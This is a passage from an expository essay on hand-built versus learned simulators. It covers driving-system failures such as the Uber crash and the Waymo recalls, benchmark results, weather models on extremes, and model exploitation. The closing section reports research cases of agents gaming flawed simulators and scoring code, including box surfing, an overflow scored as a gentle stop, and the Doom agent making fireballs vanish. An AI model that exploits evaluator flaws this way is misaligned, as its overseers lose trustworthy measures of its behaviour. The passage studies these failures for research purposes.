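| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and on a goal that depended on its class. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its earlier positions, so each time it reclassified a woman walking across the road, it treated her as an object that had just appeared.

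The system did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it could predict their path from their speed only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Classifiers for camera and lidar (laser) data are usually trained networks, so the changing labels probably came from a learned component. Design rules set the goals, discarded the woman's earlier positions when her label changed, and limited braking. The error needed both parts, because steadier labels would have preserved her earlier positions, and a rule that kept those positions would have made the changing labels less harmful. After the crash, Uber changed the rule that discarded positions.

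A correct prediction would have left time to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 44.8 mph needs about 42 m to stop, and this one was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop.

Two more rules then weakened the system's response. It suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking hard no longer could, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

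The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by a phone and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment contributed. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, but those trips could expose this gap only if someone crossed outside a crosswalk.

Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated that braking with 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. A simulator with ideal sensors would not have revealed the fault in Uber's system, because that fault began with unstable classifications.

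### Replayed and scripted traffic

To test a driving system in a simulator, engineers have to decide how the other road users will behave. nuPlan, a public simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, offers two options. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, explain both. In replayed traffic, all the others repeat their recorded movements. In scripted traffic, the other vehicles follow a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each vehicle's acceleration:

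dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it should keep. The constant a limits the vehicle's acceleration, and δ controls how the acceleration falls as v approaches v₀. On an open road the last term is close to zero, so the vehicle speeds up until it reaches its target speed. If the gap shrinks below s*, the vehicle brakes.

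A replayed driver never responds to the car under test. If that car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the replayed vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. A scripted driver responds, but only to whatever is ahead in its own lane. It won't wave anyone through, change lanes on impulse or drift while looking at a phone.

Dauner and colleagues' results include a useful check on the scripted traffic. The recorded human drive scored 94 out of 100 in replayed traffic but only 80 in scripted traffic, presumably because the scripted vehicles moved differently from the real ones and the recorded driver couldn't adapt.

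nuPlan also tells the system under test exactly where everything is, with no detection errors. Uber's changing labels could not occur in it with either kind of traffic.

### Rules against learning

nuPlan tests planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. Planners are policies rather than world models, but the results depend on two world models: the simulator's traffic and the planner's own forecast of that traffic.

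Dauner and colleagues built a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. It finds the centre line of its lane and assumes other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the one that scores best for safety, progress and comfort.

PDM-Closed scored 93 in replayed traffic and 92 in scripted traffic, while the best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. PDM-Closed had an advantage because its scoring closely resembled the benchmark's. But plain IDM, which is over twenty years older and has no such scoring, also beat every learned planner, with 76 and 77.

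The learned planners did better in open loop, which tests how well a planner predicts the human driver's path. A small network called PDM-Open, which received only the centre line and the car's own recent motion, scored 86, against 42 for PDM-Closed. In closed loop, PDM-Open scored about 50, and in one example its errors built up until the car left the road. A low error on recorded driving is therefore poor evidence that a planner can drive.

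PDM-Closed's forecast of other drivers was crude, but a perfect one barely improved its score in these scenes. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that in replayed traffic the planner scored 92.8 with the constant-speed forecast, 93.8 when given everyone's true future movements, and 41.1 with no forecast. So most scenes required a forecast that others would keep moving, but not one that predicted when they would change their minds.

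Some of PDM-Closed's failures came from the simulation rather than the planner. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, examined the 51 ordinary scenes where PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them the simulation was faulty, for example because the car began the scene off the road or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In eight, scripted vehicles did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. Six involved collisions with pedestrians, whose recorded movements the simulation replays even when the other traffic is scripted. In four, scripted vehicles ignored a car about to merge from the next lane. Only the remaining 13 were basic failures of the planner.

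Hallgarten and colleagues built 80 unusual scenes by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan recordings. All the planners did much worse on these scenes, and the learned ones had not trained on any like them.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes | Unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 31 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
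| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

PDM-Closed scored 18 at construction zones and 0 at accident sites because its rules didn't let it change lanes. Even its overall score of 42 overstates how well it drove. In the 30 scenes that required a lane change, it never reached the correct lane but scored 62 for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one. When pedestrians stepped out at places such as bus stops, it scored 48, less than IDM's 66, partly because it checked possible speeds only two seconds ahead, which was too late to avoid a collision in two scenes.

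Researchers had often argued that learned planners would cope better with situations nobody had written rules for. These results gave that argument little support in 2024, but the evidence has since changed in two ways.

Much of the rule-based planner's trouble came from a few missing manoeuvres. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) extended PDM-Closed so that it could change lanes, search for a new path at every step and relax some traffic rules when something blocked the road. Its score on the unusual scenes rose from 42 to 72. Their learned planner, which includes a small language model, scored 40, and a combination of the two scored 74. Since they designed the new rules to fix PDM-Closed's known weaknesses, the 72 is weaker evidence of how the planner would handle problems outside the benchmark.

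Learned planners can have missing entries too, because people choose their inputs. One of Ghosh and colleagues' experiments improved an existing learned planner step by step. The planner's inputs had left out stationary objects such as barriers and traffic cones, so more training could not have taught it about them. Adding these objects raised its score on hard nuPlan scenes from 59.7 to 68.5. Adding the language model and training it on descriptions of driving contributed only about two more points.

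The other change concerns the traffic. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the scripted vehicles that mattered most to the tested car with a learned model of how drivers move. The rest of the traffic replayed its recordings. On hard scenes this reversed the ranking of two leading planners:

| | Scripted traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
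| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed kept a small lead, with 90.6 against 88.5.

Peng and colleagues conclude that scripted traffic had favoured rule-based planners. The human score supports this conclusion, since a real driver got through these scenes and a realistic simulator should reflect that. The learned vehicles also kept more realistic distances. Of these vehicles, 4.8% left the drivable area, close to the 4.4% in the recordings, while none of the scripted vehicles did.

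Learned traffic that imitates the recordings naturally suits a recorded driver, and it may also suit planners that learned from similar recordings. Changing the traffic model alone changed which planner came first, but none of these tests compares the rankings with results on real roads.

### Two ways to simulate a camera

nuPlan's planners receive tidy lists of objects. A policy that steers from camera images needs a simulator that produces images, and comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance system openpilot, has tried two kinds. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained one steering policy in each and gave both to drivers.

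The reprojection simulator starts from a recorded image and an estimate of how far away each point is. It uses geometry to redraw the scene from where the car would be if it had steered differently, and fills in areas that the original camera couldn't see. Goff and colleagues list several faults:

- The scene is frozen, so swerving towards another car doesn't make its driver react.
- Errors in estimated distance distort the image, and so do the filled-in areas.
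- Headlights and reflections don't change correctly with the new viewpoint, which is most noticeable at night.
- The distortions grow with distance from the recorded position, so the simulated car usually has to stay within 4 m of it.

The policy can also exploit the last fault. The distortions grow as the car drifts, so they indicate how far it has drifted and which way to steer back, a clue that real camera images don't contain. To discourage this, the researchers added noise that limited the information passing from the image to the steering network to about 700 bits.

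The second simulator is a video world model with 500 million parameters, trained on 400,000 one-minute driving clips. Besides the past two seconds, it receives one second of recorded video from later in the same drive. This later video, which the policy doesn't see, steers the simulated drive towards a sensible ending and helps the system work out what the policy should have done.

A world model that is given the end of a video can reverse cause and effect. In one example, a simulated traffic light turns green to match the later video. This does little harm when the policy is only learning to steer, but it would ruin a test of whether a car stops at red lights.

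The world model also didn't fully carry out commands. When the researchers moved the simulated car half a metre to one side over 25 steps, the images showed it moving in the right direction but not far enough. The recorded ending may have pulled the car back. Human drivers also rarely wander like this, so the training data may have contained few examples. *ReSim* (2025) describes a related fault in earlier driving models that learned only from expert drivers. These models produced "consistently safe yet inaccurate imaginations".

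Both of comma.ai's simulators relied on recorded images and a hand-built vehicle model, so neither was purely hand-built or purely learned. The vehicle model included effects such as steering delay and wind, and was used to calculate where each command would take the car.

Goff and colleagues tested the policies in MetaDrive, a conventional driving simulator, and compared them with a policy trained only to imitate recorded driving. They then collected road data from 500 openpilot users over about two months.

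| | Imitation only | Reprojection simulator | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into the lane (MetaDrive) | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed lane changes (MetaDrive) | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error in predicting recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Trips on real roads | – | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of distance with the system on | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The imitation policy predicted recorded drives best but drove worst, the same pattern Dauner and colleagues found. Practice in either simulator fixed the poor driving, so both simulators were good enough to teach a policy to correct its own small mistakes.

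The road results don't show that one simulator produced a safer policy, because drivers choose when to switch the system on, and that choice depends on comfort, habit and road type as well as safety. The policies also controlled only the steering. A conventional cruise-control system handled speed and braking, so the comparison didn't test whether either simulator could teach a car to stop for a pedestrian.

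### The Waymo World Model

comma.ai's world model learned from ordinary driving, in which floods and wrong-way trucks are scarce. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced a model in February 2026 that is meant to fill such coverage gaps. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos and generates interactive scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

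Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a fleet's own recordings can't go far beyond them, while Genie 3 can supply knowledge from other video. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, by rearranging the road and the other road users, or by giving the car different driving commands. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

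Waymo also compares the model with scanned scenes made of Gaussian splats. A splat scene breaks down visually when the simulated car strays far from the route that was driven, because no camera recorded what was there. The learned model fills the gap with something realistic, which looks better but keeps a tester from seeing where the data ends.

Waymo says these simulations prepare its driving software for rare situations long before it encounters them on the road. It supports this with example videos rather than measurements of how accurately the model predicts rare events. A realistic image of the flooded street can test whether the software recognises water, but testing its decision to drive in also requires the model to predict what the water does to the car, which depends on depth, current and grip. CARLA's rain changes the picture but not the tyres' grip, and a generated flood could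 have the same defect.

### Floods and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the recall report Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

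The car had detected the danger, so the fault was in how it responded. On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 driving systems, and on 6 May it was still developing a permanent fix.

A second recall covered 3,871 systems capable of driverless freeway travel. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

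Neither recall report mentions simulation, so they don't show that a simulator caused these faults or that a better one would have caught them. But Waymo had published a simulated flood about two months before its car drove into a real one, which shows that generating a type of scene doesn't prove that the vehicle can handle it.

"A flooded road" can mean many different tests. Waymo's published example was a cul-de-sac with still water, while the recall concerned faster roads. Even a simulation of the right road would help only if the test counted slowing down without stopping as a failure and engineers then corrected the software. The construction events also varied. In April, cars drove past signs at closed ramps. In May, after Waymo had made changes in response, cars drove between cones from the next lane. By 29 June, every affected car had new software that recognised construction zones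 better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one.

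## How do the two kinds forecast weather extremes?

Weather services can compare every forecast with what happened, while Waymo can't wait for a real flood to check each simulated one. Physics-based and learned models forecast the same storms from similar starting conditions, and their forecasts don't change the weather.

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and steps the equations for air, heat and moisture forward in time. The usual benchmark is HRES, a high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A learned model such as FourCastNet predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours later, then takes that prediction as input for the next one. Repeating this process, called a rollout, extends the forecast over several days. Most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations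 with a physics model, so they learn some of their physics from that model.

Learned models now have better average scores than physics-based models on most measures. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that the learned model GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a learned model that produces many possible forecasts, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. But these averages mostly reflect ordinary days, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts of extremes.

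### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a gap in the training data. They trained FourCastNet five times on each of five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

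One version of the training data left out every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly the tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. That cut the data by a quarter, so a control version left out a random quarter but kept the strong storms. A third version removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, a fourth removed them only from the North Atlantic, and the last kept everything. The researchers then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

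| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About as good as with everything |
| Strong storms removed worldwide | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean basin | In that basin, every storm intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in one day in 2023. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and its pressure then staying above 980 hPa for five days. When the researchers started these models from storms whose pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, they again predicted weakening, back towards the range in their training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

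Neither the forecasts themselves nor the usual scores showed that the forecasts were wrong. The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, cyclone paths and the strength of weaker cyclones.

The results for single basins show that FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as those trained on all the data. All five datasets also included winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but low pressure alone wasn't enough for the models to learn to forecast strong tropical cyclones. Temperature contrasts drive those winter storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

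Sun and colleagues also checked whether the predicted storms obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g·(∂Z/∂r) = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The inward push from the pressure difference balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this, but FourCastNet's did not within about 200 km of the centre, even when it had trained on everything. It had learned to forecast strong storms from examples without reproducing the balance, so adding the law might not have made up for the missing examples.

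The researchers chose FourCastNet partly because newer models take much more computing power to train. They expect other learned models to have the same weakness, but they tested only FourCastNet.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested finished models on real records instead of retraining them. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 and counted any later value beyond them as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can set many records because it covers many cells.

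The study compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Over all of 2020, the learned models forecast wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times, but only GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better at most lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days. Results for 2018 were similar.

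The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if predictions for each place had a soft cap. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and it underestimated large heat and wind records only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, while physical equations do not change when the weather passes the old record.

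### Would a perfect forecast make the same error?

A straight-line error doesn't prove that a model has a cap. These three models each forecast the average of the possible outcomes, like the network that predicted an 8.2 m stop. Suppose the departure from normal temperature is m + e, where m is the predictable part and e is unpredictable. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the best average forecast is m. On days that turn out x degrees above normal, that forecast is too low on average by

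x·σ_e²/(σ_m² + σ_e²),

where σ_m² and σ_e² are the variances of m and e. If e accounts for 10% of the variance, even a perfect forecast of the average is 1 °C too low on days 10 °C above normal and 1.5 °C too low on days 15 °C above.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the soft-cap interpretation, but the objection can't fully explain HRES's advantage. If HRES were one random draw from the same possible outcomes, it would underestimate these hot days by the same amount on average as the learned models do.

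The choice of reference data explains more of the difference between HRES and the learned models. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that all three learned models beat HRES on heat and cold records when all the two-day forecasts were scored against ERA5, but that HRES beat them when the reference was the operational analysis. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference. The evidence that learned models fall short on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

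The two references, ERA5 and the operational analysis, often differ on whether a record was broken. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

### Newer models that give a range of forecasts

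An ensemble contains many forecasts, called members, so it can give a record some probability even if the members' average falls short of the record. Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one, known as IFS, on record heat in 2022. They also tested IFS after a standard statistical correction based on its earlier errors. The Brier score for each case is (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability of a record and o is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

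| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score over IFS, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9–17% | 24% |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. The correction removed most of the complete misses, so they may have come less from the equations than from an ensemble whose forecasts were too cool or too similar. But the correction also made the ensemble predict records too often.

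These results score forecasts against the operational analysis. The learned ensembles' advantage was less consistent when forecasts were scored against ERA5, but measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported it. For records set at these stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than that of IFS at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. Both learned ensembles still missed about half of these records completely, compared with 62–63% for IFS.

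Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that learned ensembles beat IFS on heat and cold records, in a comparison of four systems that used ERA5 as the reference. For heat forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over IFS came from occasions when no record fell. It raised fewer false alarms but was slightly less accurate than IFS when records did fall. Some other models improved on IFS in both cases. Results for wind were mixed, and one small model, GenCast-mini, did worse than IFS throughout.

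These findings are consistent with the withheld-cyclone experiment. Heat that breaks a record in London may be common in southern Spain, whereas FourCastNet's training data contained no tropical cyclones of comparable strength from any region. Messori and colleagues describe a case similar to the London heat, in which GraphCast and another learned model forecast Dubai's 2024 downpour up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in the models' training data. Researchers attribute the successful forecasts to similar storms elsewhere in that data.

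Learned ensembles are now very good at predicting where a cyclone will go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 41 storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm location better than IFS for about 90% of them, but it still underestimated the strongest winds.

The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 Atlantic season, which had three Category 5 hurricanes. Google DeepMind's ensemble slightly beat the official forecasts of storm paths 12 to 72 hours ahead, while GFS, the main US physics-based model, was among the least skilful. DeepMind's model also beat the official forecasts of storm strength at most lead times, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

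Learned models may still be worse at predicting unusual cyclone paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse when storms turned suddenly.

### Where physics-based models go wrong

Rising columns of air in thunderstorms can be narrower than a global model's grid cells. The model can't calculate them directly, so it uses a formula to estimate their average effect on each cell. This approximation would be needed even if the model's equations for air were exact. Grid size and the formulas for clouds and rain can therefore cause errors on ordinary days as well as extreme ones.

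Both kinds of model made errors in forecasting a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, when temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours in some places. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, the operational physics-based models moved the front too slowly. Learned models predicted its timing and position better but smoothed out the sudden drop in temperature. A physics simulation with a 600 m grid produced a sharper front but still moved it too slowly. The researchers suspect that the learned models got the timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, they could mistime an unusually slow front.

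### Combining the two

Hybrid systems can use each model for what it does well. When forecasters fed large-scale conditions from Pangu-Weather into a detailed regional physics model, they got useful forecasts of 400 mm rainfall in the July 2023 floods in northern China 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days for a system that took its conditions from GFS. Messori and colleagues find that such combinations, and learned corrections to physics forecasts, bring some of the largest and most consistent gains.

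Hybrids may also help with climates that nobody has recorded. *WIND* (2026) reports that learned models started in a warmer atmosphere drift back towards their training climate, much as FourCastNet weakened unfamiliar cyclones. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which researchers simulated oceans 4 °C warmer, and only a hybrid model changed regional climates as physics-based models did. No observations exist for that warmer world, so researchers can't rule out an error shared by the physics-based models.

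A learned model trained on a physics model's output can also reproduce that model's errors and lose some of the effects it captures. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that learned climate models trained on a physics model called SHiELD reproduced its excess of hot days. They also lost most of the lasting influence that soil moisture has on rainfall in SHiELD.

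### What should carry over to robots and cars

The withheld-cyclone result probably carries over best to robot and driving models, which learn in much the same way as weather models. A driving model trained without severe skids might predict that a car starting to skid will return to ordinary driving, and its average score on everyday trips wouldn't show the error. Recordings from elsewhere could help if they contain the same mechanism. For example, skids on ice in Norway might help a model predict skids on ice in Colorado, but hard stops on dry roads might help as little as winter storms helped with cyclones.

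The advantage of physical equations in weather forecasting extends to other fields only where engineers have equations just as good. Newton's laws still apply to a box heavier than any in the recordings. No comparable law predicts when a pedestrian will step into the road, and there is no particular reason to expect a traffic rule written for ordinary drivers to hold for unusual ones. Contact between objects is an intermediate case, because engineers know the basic mechanics but simplify the surfaces.

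Robots and cars also lack much of what makes weather forecasting work. Forecasters have decades of global data on the main variables, and they use new observations to correct the starting state several times a day. A robot's camera may never record friction or the weight of a closed box. A bad prediction can also lead a robot to take an action that isn't in the training data, whereas a bad forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path.

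## What happens when an agent is trained inside a flawed model?

Training an agent inside a world model reinforces actions that lead to high predicted reward. A prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model is wrong, and the training signal doesn't distinguish the two. The policy therefore drifts towards states where the model's errors raise the predicted reward, which researchers call model exploitation.

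Picking the policy with the highest predicted score is enough to favor policies that the model overrates. Suppose an engineer uses a model to compare 100 policies, each actually worth 50 points. The model's errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 62.5 on average, so the chosen policy will be overrated by about 12.5 points. With 10,000 policies, it will be overrated by about 19. Reinforcement learning tries a great many variations, and each round starts from the policies that scored highest in the previous one.

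### How far can the scores drift apart?

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, gives an upper bound on the gap between a policy's value in a model and its value in reality. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), or 100 if γ = 0.99.

Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, over every state and action. If ε = 0.001, we can pair the model's random draws with reality's so that, from the same state and action, they differ at most once in a thousand steps on average. Now run one policy in both, from the same start:

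1. Two rollouts that still agree separate at the next step with probability at most ε. The chance that they have separated by step t is therefore at most tε.
2. The rollouts earn the same reward until they separate, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most tε.
3. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

|V_model − V_real| ≤ Σ γᵗ·tε = γε/(1−γ)².

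With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the value can be wrong by up to 9.9 out of a maximum of 100. With γ = 0.9, it can be wrong by only 0.09 out of 10. Looking ten times further ahead makes the possible error about eleven times as large as a share of the maximum. Using the exact chance of separation, which is slightly below tε, lowers the bound from 9.9 to 9.0, and no general bound can be lower.

The proof does not depend on where the model came from, so the lemma holds for physics engines as well as neural networks. But ε is hard to know because it is the worst error over all states and actions, while testers usually measure the average error over situations they thought to test. A model that is perfect except for one untested action can have an ε of 1, and training may lead the policy to that action. This version of the lemma is also poorly suited to simulators that predict a single exact outcome,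 because a predicted position that is off by a millimetre counts as complete disagreement.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when a model can put two policies in the wrong order. If J is a policy's value, a model is exploitable when there are policies π and π′ such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists if policies can vary continuously. Unless the model ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value, some small change to some policy will raise its value in the model and lower it in reality. This is true even among policies close to the best. However, the definition counts even tiny reversals, and the proof covers only finite sets of states and actions. The paper also calculates how far ahead it is safe to plan. With ε = 0.001, no reversal can exceed one point in both the model and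 reality if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most about 32 steps.

### Exploits in physics engines

Researchers collected examples of exploitation long before they had theorems about it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers many such examples from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and vary the highest-scoring designs.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulator that used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. For a part swinging on a spring, this method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω is the angular frequency and Δt is the length of the step. A part that swings ten times as fast therefore has a hundred times the percentage gain in energy per step. Sims's creatures learned to twitch small body parts rapidly, which propelled them through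 the water at unrealistic speeds. Others knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

In a later project on soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, and the robots moved across the floor by vibrating. The researchers stopped this by increasing the damping on contact, setting a minimum robot size and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

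In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Some controllers applied a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, which the scoring code treated as a perfectly gentle stop. Feldt had expected a hard problem and became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. Hiders built shelters from boxes, seekers used ramps to climb in, and hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers thought that would be the last new strategy. But after 380 million games, seekers started climbing onto a box, grabbing it and "surfing" it to the shelter. This worked because an agent's move action applied a force to its body whether or not it was touching the ground.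 The physics engine calculated the result of that force as designed, but nobody had written a rule that an agent needs something to push against.

Hiders also found an error in the contact physics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiders pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle to send them through the wall, where the seekers couldn't reach them.

### The Doom agent and its fireballs

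The best-known exploit of a learned model comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). In their version of the video game *Doom*, monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the agent tries to survive as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network on 10,000 randomly played games to predict what would happen next and whether the agent would die. They then trained the agent's controller entirely on these predictions.

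In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the actual game. The controller could read the network's internal memory as well as its predicted observations, which made it easier to find movements that pushed the network into an unrealistic state.

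They addressed this by adding randomness. The network predicts several possible continuations with different probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the sampled outcomes vary. At a very low temperature, the model almost never samples a continuation in which a monster fires, so the agent faces little danger. At a higher temperature, monsters do fire and their fireballs move less predictably, so a trick that depends on an exact sequence of predictions is less likely to work.

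| Temperature | Average survival in the learned model | Average survival in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Acting at random | – | 210 |

The two agents with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better in the actual game than acting at random. Someone who saw only the middle column would have chosen the worst agent. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature because the actual game was easy to run, but the same search on a robot would need many real trials.

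Domain randomisation gives hand-built simulators similar protection, but it wouldn't have stopped box surfing, because every variant would have lacked the same rule.

### Ensembles and short rollouts

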